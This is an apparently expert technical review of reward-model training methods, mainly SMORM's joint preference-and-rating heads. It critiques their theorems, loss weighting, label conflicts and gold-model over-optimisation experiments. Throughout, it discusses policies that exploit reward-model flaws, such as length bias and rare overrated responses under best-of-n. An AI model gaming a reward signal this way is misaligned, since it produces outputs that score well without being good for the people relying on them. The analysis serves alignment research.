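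The screening depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both have learned to prefer longer answers, each will reject correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter answer won. Neither model will then train on the examples that could correct the bias. Flipping labels at random doesn't test for this, because the flips favour no particular kind of answer.

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the policy and the reward model to train each other. They first train the policy with DPO on responses ranked by the reward model. They then train the reward model on new pairs, in which the updated policy's response to a prompt counts as better than the previous policy's. This needs no further human labels and keeps the reward model's training data close to the policy's current outputs.

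The updated policy may be worse than the old one, so Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the current reward model scores the newer response lower by more than one standard deviation of its scores for the older responses. They also stop if no version of the new policy beats the old one on at least 60% of 2,000 test prompts. After two rounds, the reward model's RewardBench score had risen from 84.7 to 87.0, with nearly all of the gain in reasoning. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions judged by GPT-4, the policy's length-adjusted win rate was 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model.

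Both safeguards rely on the reward model's own scores, so they would miss a policy that had learned to exploit a flaw in that model. Responses that exploit the flaw would then enter the training data as preferred examples, as in the collapse that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan describe. Shi and colleagues warn of over-optimisation if the rounds continue without limit. SMORM's labels stay fixed, so it avoids this loop but can't adapt when the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the two datasets.

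### Human or AI ratings

Which ratings work better seems to depend on the backbone. Zhang and colleagues trained models with only a rating head on two datasets, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Backbone | HelpSteer2 (20,000 responses, human ratings) | UltraFeedback (240,000 responses, GPT-4 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.8 | 50.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 66.0 | 76.3 |

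The paper cites the Gemma result in favour of human ratings, but the Mistral result favours AI ratings by a wider margin. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and attributes, so neither row isolates the effect of who did the rating. The paper also objects that a reward model trained on AI ratings may learn the rater's biases and pass them on to the policy, which accuracy figures like these would not reveal.

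Models with such biases may even score higher on RewardBench, because GPT-4 supplied some of its labels. Wang and colleagues compared their best model, trained on human labels, with a competing model whose training data included GPT-4 judgements. The competitor led by at most 2.2 points on difficult chat pairs with human labels, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those with GPT-4 labels. A developer choosing between human and AI ratings should therefore compare the resulting models on pairs that people labelled.

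Collecting more attributes doesn't always help either. In the same study, the rating-trained model that scored 93.0 on RewardBench used only helpfulness ratings, while one trained on all five HelpSteer2 attributes scored 92.4. These models had no preference head, so the result may not apply to SMORM, where the extra attributes are supposed to improve the features. A joint model with helpfulness as its only rating would still be an easy baseline for testing whether the other four attributes are worth collecting.

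### Balancing the losses and the datasets

Setting λ to 1 doesn't give the two losses equal influence. In the worked example, the rating gradient on f(chosen) is about eight times as long as the preference gradient, and a λ of about 0.12 would make them equal. The preference gradient on a response's features can never be longer than w_S, however badly the model ranks the pair, while the rating gradient grows with the rating error.

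The imbalance is likely to be worst at the start of training. The good sky answer has ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, so a new rating head that predicts 0 for everything has a loss of 50 on it. A preference head that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69. Much of the early rating error arises because the head hasn't learned the average ratings yet, and the backbone shouldn't have to change to correct that. Subtracting each attribute's average from its ratings before training removes this part of the error. Dividing by the standard deviation also stops attributes with a wide spread from dominating the rating loss.

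The rating scale also matters, since using 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 4 would multiply the squared errors by 625. AdamW adapts its step sizes to the overall size of the gradients, but it does not correct the ratio between two losses already added together. To choose λ, it helps to record the length of each loss's gradient with respect to the features over a few hundred batches. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 10 before recommending 1 as the default.

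If the preference and rating datasets differ in size, the balance between the two losses can change without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer shuffles 80,000 preference pairs and 20,000 rated responses together. An average batch of 16 then has about 13 pairs and 3 rated responses, and about 3% of batches have no ratings at all. If the code sums the losses in a batch and divides by 16, the rating loss has a quarter of its intended weight relative to the preference loss. Averaging each loss over its own examples restores the intended weight, but the rating gradient remains noisy because it comes from few responses.

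Drawing equal numbers from the two datasets at every step avoids the noise. But the model then trains on each rated response four times for every pass over the preference pairs, so it may start to memorise the ratings. If it did, the error on a held-out set of ratings would stop falling while the training error continued to fall.

Training in two stages removes the need for λ. Wang and colleagues trained on ratings first and preferences second. Compared with training on ratings alone, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss in the second stage lowered the RewardBench score slightly, to 92.7, while multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference (1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better) raised it to 93.7. However, nothing in the second stage preserves the features learned from the ratings, whereas in joint training the rating loss keeps acting on them until the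 end.

### When labels conflict

If the annotator in the worked example had given the chosen response a 1, the rating would conflict with the preference label. The rating gradient would be (1, 2) and the total would be (0.73, 2). The step would then lower the first feature of the chosen response and shrink its lead in preference score from 1 to 0.95, whereas the preference loss alone would increase the lead.

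A preference label and a rating can conflict even when both are correct, as when a judge prefers a response that is less helpful but safer. Because the heads have separate weights, training can eventually fit both labels if the backbone has features that distinguish helpfulness from safety. Dropping every conflicting example would remove the cases that teach the backbone this distinction. Other conflicts come from careless labels, and fitting those requires features that don't reflect any real property of the responses.

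Disagreement among annotators about a single pair is easier to deal with. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people usually compared each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues used the three most similar answers. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were more than two points apart, and a further 22% where the average rounded to zero. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, because they removed the least consistent answers. The filter also removes close calls that might have taught a preference head fine distinctions. A joint model can still use the responses in those pairs, because each has ratings.

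Ratings and preferences conflict less if the same people give both. Annotators for this dataset rated both responses before comparing them, and the strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues found much weaker agreement, although people may also adjust their comparison to match the ratings they have just given.

If the two datasets come from different sources, such as human preferences and GPT-4 ratings, conflicts between them stay hidden because no response has both labels. Having the AI rater score a few hundred of the preference pairs would reveal them. Scattered cases where the rater reverses the human preference on a close pair are probably noise, and weighting pairs by preference strength reduces their effect. If the rater consistently gives higher ratings to longer answers that people rejected, the rating data is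 biased, and lowering λ would only reduce the bias's influence on the features.

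## Whether the theory shows that joint training limits over-optimisation

Zhang and colleagues support SMORM with three mathematical results. Theorem 1 links the scores of the two heads, Lemma 1 links errors in scores to errors in preferences, and Theorem 2 compares joint training with training each head alone. The results give some reason to expect more accurate scores on text like the training data, provided the two kinds of label agree. They do not show that a policy will find fewer errors to exploit. Zhang and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract makes the same theoretical claims as their July 2025 preprint.

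### Theorem 1: a floor under the mean rating

Write r_S for the preference score and r_M for the mean of the predicted ratings. By Theorem 1 there are constants c and ε, neither of them negative, such that for every prompt and response

r_M(x, y) ≥ c · r_S(x, y) − ε.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high preference score guarantees a respectable mean rating. They use this to explain why policies trained on the preference score alone (SMORM-F) did about as well as policies trained on both heads (SMORM-M).

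The theorem's main assumption, stated in matrix form, amounts to the rating head scoring chosen responses above rejected ones on average. The constant c is the average lead of chosen over rejected responses in mean rating, divided by their average lead in preference score. If chosen responses lead by 0.3 rating points and 1.5 preference points, c is 0.2. A developer can measure both leads on held-out pairs. The assumption is plausible for helpfulness and correctness, but less obviously so for a mean that also includes verbosity and complexity.

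The proof splits the average weight vector of the rating head into two parts,

w̄ = c·w_S + e,

where e gives chosen and rejected responses the same score on average. It follows that r_M = c·r_S + e·f, and ε is a limit on how large e·f can become. Zhang and colleagues obtain

ε = B‖E‖ / √λ_min.

Here B is the maximum length of a feature vector, ‖E‖ measures the leftover part of the rating weights in rescaled coordinates, and λ_min is the smallest variance (strictly, mean square) of the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses in any direction. With B = 10 and ‖E‖ = 0.1, ε is 10 if λ_min is 0.01 and 100 if λ_min is 0.0001. On a rating scale from 0 to 4, a floor that may be 10 points too low is no constraint.

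Very small variances are likely. A feature that reflects only the topic of the prompt is identical for both responses in a pair, so its difference has no variance. The formula then gives no finite ε. Zhang and colleagues justify assuming positive variance by saying that the feature space has more dimensions than the intrinsic rank of the data, but that would leave some directions with no variance, which contradicts the assumption. Bounding e·f directly by B‖e‖ avoids the division, though the result can still exceed the rating scale. B is also a concern because it has to cover every response a policy might produce. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues identify excessive spread in the lengths of feature vectors as the main source of over-optimisation.

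Even a small ε gives only a floor, and a higher floor does not mean a higher rating. Take c = 0.5 and ε = 1. The proof limits e·f in both directions, so it also supplies a ceiling:

| Response | Preference score | Floor | Ceiling | Possible mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A has the higher preference score and the higher floor, yet B can have the higher mean rating. The bounds rule this out only when A's lead in preference score exceeds 2ε/c, which is 4 points in this example. Zhang and colleagues hope that a strong preference head can guide the rating head's choices, but the theorem doesn't establish this when the preference scores are close.

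### What Theorem 1 leaves out

The proof treats the features as fixed. Any two linear heads on the same features allow the split w̄ = c·w_S + e, even if they are fitted separately on a frozen backbone. The inequality therefore cannot be evidence for joint training. Zhang and colleagues argue that c falls to zero if nobody trains a rating head. They get this result by setting the correlation between features and ratings to zero, but leaving the rating loss out of training doesn't remove that correlation. Someone could fit a rating head to the features of a model already trained only on preferences and find a positive c.

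The proof also replaces the logistic (Bradley–Terry) loss with a squared loss, claiming that their solutions point in the same direction, which is not true in general. Suppose half the pairs differ only in feature 1 and the other half only in feature 2, each by one unit. The response with more of the feature wins 60% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second. For a winning share p, the best weight is log[p/(1 − p)] under the logistic loss and 2p − 1 under the squared loss, so the weight on feature 2 is about 5.4 times the weight on feature 1 under the logistic loss, but 4 times under the squared loss.

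| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Score of (5, 0) | Score of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.41 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 2.20 |
| Squared loss | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The two solutions rank the responses (5, 0) and (0, 1) in opposite orders. This mistake is easy to fix, because the inequality requires only two linear heads and c can be calculated from their measured leads. The inequality therefore depends little on how the heads were trained.

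For over-optimisation, the more serious limitation is that Theorem 1 relates one learned score to another, not to true quality. Suppose again that c = 0.5 and ε = 1, and that a policy finds a bad response with an inflated preference score of 9. Its predicted mean rating must then be at least 3.5 out of 4, so the rating head overrates the response too. A small ε makes the theorem stronger but leaves the heads less room to disagree, and their disagreement might have exposed the error.

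### Lemma 1: from score errors to preference errors

Lemma 1 is a more useful result, although it concerns reward models in general rather than joint training. Let g be the true score of a response, r the predicted score and e = r − g the error. The model's predicted probability that response A beats response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), and the true probability is σ(g(A) − g(B)). Bounding the gap between these probabilities takes three steps.

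1. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so the two probabilities differ by at most ¼|e(A) − e(B)|.
2. The average of |e(A) − e(B)| is at most the square root of the average of (e(A) − e(B))².
3. That average square equals the average of e(A)² plus the average of e(B)², minus twice the average of e(A)e(B). With MSE for the mean squared error of a single score, this is at most 2·MSE, provided the average of e(A)e(B) is not negative.

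Hence

average preference error ≤ ¼ √(2·MSE).

An MSE of 0.04 would limit the average error in the preference probability to about 0.07.

The published lemma omits the proviso in the last step. The proviso holds automatically when A and B are independent samples from the same policy for the same prompt, but it can fail when pairs contrast in some attribute that the model misjudges. Suppose that every pair has one long and one short response, and that the model scores the long one a point too high and the short one a point too low. The MSE is 1, so the lemma gives a limit of 0.354. If the short response is truly better by one point, the model rates the long one better by one point, and the probability is wrong by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. Without the proviso, the safe limit is ½√MSE, or 0.5. The two limits differ only by a factor of √2, but a length bias is the kind of error that produces negatively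 correlated errors within a pair.

Preference training also does not control the MSE. The Bradley–Terry loss does not change when the same amount is added to every score on a prompt, and *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) likewise treats the learned reward as correct only up to an additive constant. A preference head whose scores are all 10 points too high has an MSE of 100 and a preference error of zero. The lemma then limits a difference between two probabilities to 3.5, although such a difference can never exceed 1. Removing each prompt's average error before computing the MSE would make the lemma more informative.

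### Theorem 2: more labels, less variance

Of the three results, only Theorem 2 compares joint training with the alternative. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. When a mean is estimated from n observations with noise variance σ², the information is n/σ², and its inverse, σ²/n, is the variance of the estimate. Information from independent datasets adds up, so adding 50 observations to 100 of the same quantity, all with noise variance 1, reduces the variance of the estimate from 1/100 to 1/150.

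Zhang and colleagues apply this to the backbone that both heads share. The preference data supply some information about its parameters. The ratings can only add to that, so the parameters become less variable from one training set to another, and so do the scores. The expected squared error of a score is

bias² + variance + label noise.

The theory assumes that the bias is about zero, and the label noise does not depend on the training method. Lower variance therefore means lower error for the preference head, and the same argument applies to the rating head.

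The reasoning is standard for small models with plenty of data, but it does not carry over directly to language models. The 20,000 rated responses in HelpSteer2 have five ratings each, so they can add information in at most 100,000 directions of parameter space, while the smaller backbone has 2 billion parameters. The strict gain in every direction stated in the theorem is therefore impossible here, and the proof establishes a gain only along the gradient of the preference score. Because the parameters far outnumber the data, the finite-sample information matrix also has no inverse, so inferring less variance from more information is at best an analogy.

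Zhang and colleagues also add up the information from all the ratings as if their noise were independent, although their set-up allows it to be correlated. One annotator usually gives all five ratings of a response, so a careless reading can distort all of them. As with correlated heads in an ensemble, a second label adds little when the noise is highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, two labels carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones.

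The argument for a strict gain relies on a positive correlation between the attributes and overall quality. But the gain in the proof is a sum of squares, so a negative correlation would work equally well. That is reasonable if one backbone can fit both tasks perfectly, because any true information about its parameters then helps. The argument therefore depends mainly on this assumption of no bias.

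### When the second task does harm

A small estimation problem shows how much depends on that assumption. Someone wants to know a quantity a and has 100 observations of it with unit noise. Their average has an expected squared error of 1/100. There are also 50 observations, equally noisy, of a related quantity a + δ. The average of all 150 has a variance of 1/150, but it is off by δ/3, so its expected squared error is

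1/150 + δ²/9.

Pooling is better only if δ² is below 0.03, which means δ must be below about 0.17. With ten times as much data of both kinds, the limit on δ falls to about 0.055.

| δ | 100 observations alone | With 50 related ones | 1,000 observations alone | With 500 related ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0067 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0078 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0010 | 0.0107 |

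At δ = 0.1, pooling helps with the small datasets and hurts with the large ones, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias. Theorem 2 is a large-sample result, and a slight mismatch between the tasks hurts most, relative to training alone, when samples are large.

SMORM is less exposed to this problem than the example, because its heads have separate weights. If annotators differ only in the scale they use, the rating head can adjust for this. δ represents the remaining disagreement over which features the backbone should compute.

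Giving the related data less weight also limits the harm. At δ = 0.3 the best weight is about 8%, whereas simple pooling gives those data a third of the weight. The error at the best weight is 0.0092, slightly lower than when the related data are ignored. Some positive weight always helps a little in this problem, but choosing it requires a good estimate of δ. In SMORM the corresponding choice is λ, the weight of the rating loss, so an improvement at one value of λ does not imply an improvement at another.

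There is evidence that joint training can do harm. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes policies that were trained on a weighted sum of objectives and kept improving on the easy ones while getting worse on others. These were policies, not reward models, but the image-editing reward model described earlier also lost accuracy when its language head learned critiques of the wrong images. A second task on a shared backbone can therefore make the main head less accurate, and Theorem 2 assumes that this does not happen.

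### When pairwise labels help pointwise prediction

Two analyses from 2026 are more explicit about the conditions. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a dataset with numerical scores for several responses to each prompt. A developer can fit the reward function to the scores or to the differences between scores on the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues assume that the true reward is a part the model can represent plus an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt; for example, raters might mark responses to medical questions more harshly. Taking differences cancels that amount.

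For a finite set of candidate functions, fitting score differences instead of raw scores removes an error term that no amount of data would reduce. It also makes better use of multiple responses to the same prompt, because one term in the error bound then shrinks with the total number of responses rather than the number of prompts. That term grows with the scale of the rewards, and with 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, it has a factor of 1/40,000 instead of 1/10,000.

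For linear functions of fixed features, neither fitting to raw scores nor fitting to differences is always better. Suppose length has a variance of 1 between prompts and only 0.1 among the responses to one prompt. A fit to raw scores estimates the effect of length from both kinds of variation, while a fit to differences uses only the variation within prompts, so with many responses per prompt its estimate has about eleven times the variance of the raw fit's. But if raters are more lenient on prompts that call for long answers, the raw fit will overestimate the effect of length.

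Lee and colleagues compare the two losses as alternatives, so their results don't show whether using both is better. The results suggest a weakness in SMORM, however. Its rating head fits raw ratings, so differences in leniency between prompts influence the shared features. HelpSteer2 has two responses to each prompt, so a developer could train the rating head on the difference between their ratings, at least as a comparison.

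Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, do study joint training. Their judge is a language model that decides whether a single response meets a criterion, and they also train it to pick which of two responses does. They approximate each loss as a bowl around its own optimum. If the pointwise loss has optimum θ₁ and curvature h₁ along some direction, the pairwise loss has θ₂ and h₂, and w is the pointwise share of the data, joint training ends at

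[w·h₁·θ₁ + (1 − w)·h₂·θ₂] / [w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂].

Each loss therefore has most influence where it is most sharply curved. Suppose that w is one half and that the right value of two parameters is 0:

| Parameter | Pointwise optimum (curvature) | Pairwise optimum (curvature) | Joint training | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.0 (10) | 1.0 (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Criterion | 0.8 (0.1) | 0.0 (10) | 0.01 | 0.4 |

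The pointwise data determine the tone parameter well and the criterion parameter badly, and the pairwise data do the reverse. Joint training gets both nearly right. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models gets neither right, because it moves every parameter by the same fraction.

From this, Zangooei and colleagues derive a test for whether a pairwise loss is worth adding. The loss's slope should be close to zero at the pointwise optimum, because a steep slope there would pull the model away from that optimum and introduce bias, much like a large δ in the estimation problem. The loss should also curve sharply in the directions where pointwise labels are weak, because otherwise it contributes nothing.

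They built their data to meet both conditions. For each labelled response, one language model wrote a counterfactual, a response to the same query that should get the opposite verdict but otherwise differ as little as possible from the original. Another model checked the pair in both orders. On six yes-or-no criteria, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on both formats reached an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 90.4. Pointwise training alone gave 87.9, and averaging the weights of two specialised models gave 86.6.

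These results are consistent with the analysis but do not show that the mechanism it describes caused them. Each model had a single training seed. The joint model was trained on about twice as many examples over the same number of passes. These included new responses written by a much larger model, and no comparison tested the effect of adding those responses as ordinary pointwise examples. On the correctness criterion, the same question could appear in both training and test data with different answers. The gain on safety leakage, from 88.6 to 89.6, was within the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

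SMORM reverses the roles, making preferences the main task and ratings the addition. Its construction does not ensure that the rating loss is flat at the preference optimum, because the two datasets can have different prompts and annotators. Unrelated responses that are rated also differ in many respects at once, the weakness that the counterfactual pairs were meant to correct.

A developer can check the slope directly by training the preference model alone, fitting a rating head to its frozen features, and then measuring the gradient of the rating loss with respect to the backbone. An average gradient near zero would mean that the ratings agree with the existing features. A large average gradient could reflect either useful new information or conflict, and only accuracy on held-out preferences would show which.

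### Average error and a policy that searches

Even if all the assumptions hold and joint training lowers the reward model's average error, that average doesn't represent the errors on the policy's responses, because optimisation favours responses that the model overrates.

A reward model with a lower average error can still be easier to over-optimise, as two invented models show. Model P is exact, except that it overrates one response in 10,000 by 20 points, so its MSE is 400/10,000 = 0.04. Model Q has an independent, normally distributed error with variance 0.25 on every response. By Lemma 1, the average preference error is at most 0.07 for P and 0.18 for Q, so P looks better. But if true quality has variance 1, best-of-n with n = 10,000 will return P's overrated response on about 63% of prompts. With Q, if quality is also normally distributed, each extra point of score still brings 0.8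 points of quality on average. Policy training could exploit P's error too, since raising the overrated response's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half takes only about 3.9 nats of KL divergence.

Lee and colleagues address this with a coverage condition, which concerns how well the data represent the responses a policy will choose. If a policy makes no response more than C times as likely as it is in the data, the expected squared error on its responses is at most C times the MSE. For the policy that exploits P, C is 5,000, so the limit is 5,000 × 0.04 = 200. The actual expected squared error is also 200, because half the policy's responses have a squared error of 400. The three results for SMORM contain no such factor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GRM's gold score levelled off under best-of-n because it has no guarantee of low preference error, but Lemma 1 would not give that guarantee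 for selected responses either.

Under best-of-n, C can be as large as n. If joint training cut the MSE by a third, as in the estimation problem with δ = 0, the worst-case limit at n = 608 would be the same as at n = 405 without it. Real errors may be far from the worst case, and joint training might shrink the large, rare ones by more than a third. It might instead leave them unchanged and improve accuracy only on ordinary responses, and Theorem 2 is compatible with either outcome.

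## What the experiments on joint training found

The theory does not show whether a policy finds fewer errors to exploit in a jointly trained reward model, so the evidence has to come from policies optimised against one. Zhang and colleagues ran several such experiments with SMORM, and its gold scores rose in all of them. It is less certain how much of SMORM's lead over the competing reward models comes from joint training, because most of them had fewer labels and GRM seems to have done worse in these experiments than in its developers' own.

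### Gold scores under best-of-n and PPO

The design closely follows the gold-model experiments that Yang, Ding and colleagues ran with GRM:

- The policy was Gemma with 2 billion parameters (gemma-2B-it).
- The gold model was a Mistral reward model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the whole of Unified-Feedback.
- PPO made one pass over 20,000 Unified-Feedback prompts, with no KL penalty and responses of up to 512 tokens.
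- For best-of-n, the policy generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, which corresponds to about 5 nats.

In the in-distribution setting, the reward models learned from 20,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the policy's training prompts. In the out-of-distribution setting, they learned from 80,000 pairs from a different collection, Skywork80K. SMORM also learned from HelpSteer2 ratings in both settings.

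The table describes the gold scores for reward models built on Gemma. A dash marks combinations for which Zhang and colleagues describe no result.

| Reward model | PPO, in distribution | Best-of-n, in distribution | PPO, out of distribution | Best-of-n, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | rose slowly, then fell | fell | below SMORM | below SMORM |
| ODIN | – | – | fell | rose modestly |
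| GRM | rose quickly, then fell | rose slowly, then levelled off | rose | fell |
| Separate preference and rating models | – | – | rose steadily | rose steadily |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | rose throughout | rose throughout | highest | highest |

Surprisingly, in the best-of-n test (last column), the ordinary reward model led to higher gold scores than GRM and ODIN, two published methods for limiting over-optimisation. The two separate models led to scores in between.

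With Mistral as the reward model's backbone, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation out of distribution. SMORM still reached higher gold scores, and its lead over GRM was wider than in distribution. This is evidence that SMORM learned a better reward, but not that it prevents over-optimisation, because there was little to prevent. The out-of-distribution reward models were also trained on four times as many preference pairs as the in-distribution ones, which may have made up for the unfamiliar prompts.

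Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a best-of-n curve that is still rising at 5 nats may peak later. The PPO runs were also short. If each prompt produced one response, the policy went through 20,000 episodes, a hundredth as many as Ziegler and colleagues used. In distribution, the ordinary model's gold score had already started to fall within this range and SMORM's had not, so SMORM at least delayed the decline, though it is unknown where its score peaks.

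The choice of gold model adds some uncertainty. The gold model was trained on the same collection as the in-distribution reward models, so they may share errors that the gold score can't reveal. Out of distribution, Skywork80K's labels may follow different standards from the gold model's, and a falling gold score could partly reflect that difference. Yang, Ding and colleagues relabelled their preference pairs with the gold model to avoid such a mismatch, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention doing so. Neither problem easily explains SMORM's lead over the ordinary model, because both models used the same preference pairs, and the HelpSteer2 ratings were collected separately by Wang and colleagues.

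The curves have no error bars, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used. If each curve shows a single run, part of the gap between two methods could be due to chance.

### Extra labels or a shared backbone

SMORM has both a second head and the ratings, while the ordinary model has neither. The fairest comparison is therefore with the two separate models, which together learned from the same pairs and ratings. Their reward combined a preference score with a mean rating, as SMORM-M's does, but SMORM-M reached higher gold scores under both PPO and best-of-n. This favours the shared backbone, but it is only one comparison, with Gemma in the out-of-distribution setting. The outcome may also depend on how the two separate scores were scaled before being combined, because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural range.

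SMORM-F also supports this. It scores responses without the rating head, so the ratings can only have helped by changing the features. In the out-of-distribution experiment with Gemma, the ratings added no new text, but in distribution, HelpSteer2 also gave SMORM about 20,000 responses that the ordinary model was not trained on.

A preliminary experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model comes closer to holding the labels fixed. Zhang and colleagues converted ratings into preference pairs and trained SMORM on both, so the pairs added no new judgements. The scores are percentages on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50.

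| Source of all labels | Rating head alone | SMORM-L | Preference head alone | SMORM-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 51.3 | 56.8 | – | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.0 | 56.3 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

The rating head gained about six points from adding a second loss on the same information. But the models trained on one loss were hardly better than guessing, and the gains came from different categories in the two datasets. With HelpSteer2, the rating head's score on reasoning rose from 54.2 to 73.3, while its score on ordinary chat fell from 55.8 to 50.7. With UltraFeedback, chat rose from 70.3 to 90.2 and reasoning fell slightly. If joint training simply produced better features, the pattern would probably be more similar across the two datasets.

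### How well the comparison with GRM holds up

Zhang and colleagues argue that GRM is unstable because generating text and predicting rewards are conflicting tasks. To test this, they varied the weight of the second loss in both GRM and SMORM, using 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They trained each model on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, and SMORM also on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, SMORM-F beat the ordinary preference model at every weight except 10, where it was slightly worse. SMORM-L beat a model with only a rating head at every weight except 0.01. Both SMORM heads therefore kept their advantage over at least a tenfold range of weights, from 0.1 to 1.

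GRM scored between about 45 and 65 in the weight sweep, below the ordinary model at every weight. This conflicts with the paper's main results for the same 40,000 pairs and Gemma backbone, where the ordinary model scores 64.2 and three of the four GRM variants score between 66.6 and 69.5. The main results use figures published by GRM's developers, whereas the sweep required new training runs.

Some of the sweep's weights do not suit GRM's published loss, in which the two weights add up to one. A weight of 1 would remove the reward loss and 10 would make its weight negative, so the sweep must have used a different form of the loss. But 0.01 is GRM's default, and at that weight the sweep should have roughly matched the main results. The mismatch may have arisen because the sweep used the usual next-token loss, which Yang, Ding and colleagues found needs a weight about ten times smaller. However,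 Zhang and colleagues say they followed GRM's original implementation, so the cause remains unclear.

The conflict also makes the gold curves harder to trust, because the out-of-distribution experiments needed newly trained GRM models too. There is a similar discrepancy in the in-distribution experiments, where GRM's gold score fell late in PPO, although it had risen throughout a run of the same length in its developers' experiments. If the new GRM models were weaker than the originals, the curves overstate SMORM's advantage over GRM, but not its advantage over the ordinary model.

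The ODIN paper did not use a gold model, so it offers no such check. Zhang and colleagues take ODIN's falling gold score under PPO as a sign that correcting length alone is not enough. That is plausible, but the curves do not show which flaw the policy exploited.

### GPT-4o's comparisons of the final policies

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the responses that policies trained with PPO gave to 500 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with SMORM-F.

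| Reward models' training data | Opponent's reward model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs; HelpSteer2 ratings for SMORM | Ordinary | 75.7 | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| 40,000 pairs; HelpSteer2 ratings for SMORM | GRM | 69.5 | 0.4 | 30.1 |
| 400,000 pairs; UltraFeedback ratings for SMORM | Ordinary | 71.3 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| 400,000 pairs; UltraFeedback ratings for SMORM | GRM | 65.7 | 0.7 | 33.6 |

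These results are useful because the judge is not the gold model. With 500 prompts, the sampling error on a win rate of 75.7% is about two points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the margin. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The win rates also compare only the final policies, so they don't show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

GPT-4o was instructed to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail. Rating detail could favour longer answers, and Zhang and colleagues do not report answer lengths. In the 400,000-pair setting, SMORM was also trained on ratings by GPT-4, an earlier model from the same developer as GPT-4o, so the two GPT models may share some preferences.

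### Accuracy of the preference head

The accuracy tests measure how well SMORM ranks fixed pairs of responses, with no policy trained to exploit its errors. On RewardBench, SMORM-F had the highest average score in all four combinations of backbone and dataset. As in the GPT-4o comparison, SMORM's ratings came from HelpSteer2 when it was trained on 40,000 pairs and from UltraFeedback when it was trained on 400,000.

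| Backbone | Preference pairs | Ordinary | Best GRM variant | SMORM-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 40,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 40,000 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

SMORM scores 3.5 to 9.3 points higher than the ordinary model, and the gain is larger with fewer preference pairs, where extra labels should help most. It leads GRM by at most 1.5 points. With 2,985 test prompts, the sampling error on each score is about 0.8 points, so these leads are weak evidence that SMORM ranks responses better than GRM.

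One of SMORM-F's leads, over the linear GRM, may not exist. The SMORM paper lists a score of 76.2 for the linear GRM with the SFT loss, a Mistral backbone and 40,000 pairs, and credits its baseline figures to GRM's developers. But Yang, Ding and colleagues report 78.3 for a linear GRM with 40,000 pairs, which is higher than SMORM-F's 77.8.

The averages also hide large differences between categories. With Gemma and 40,000 pairs, SMORM-F scored 81.1 on safety, compared with 66.2 for the ordinary model and 65.4 for the best GRM variant. On reasoning it scored 62.7, while the same GRM variant scored 77.0. With 400,000 pairs, SMORM-F raised the Gemma score on Chat-Hard, the category of difficult chat pairs, from 38.0 to 45.5, but the model still chose the worse response more often than the better one. A policy trained against this model could still gain reward by writing the kind of response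 it wrongly prefers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested accuracy on the data sources that GRM's developers had used, this time with HelpSteer2 ratings at both sizes. With 400,000 pairs and a Gemma backbone, SMORM-F scored 76.0 on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, 83.2 on HHH-Alignment and 73.4 on MT-Bench. These scores were 3.9, 9.8 and 2.2 points higher than the ordinary model's. The largest gain was on an unfamiliar test set, as it was for GRM. On MT-Bench, SMORM-F tied with GRM and was slightly behind the ensemble of three models.

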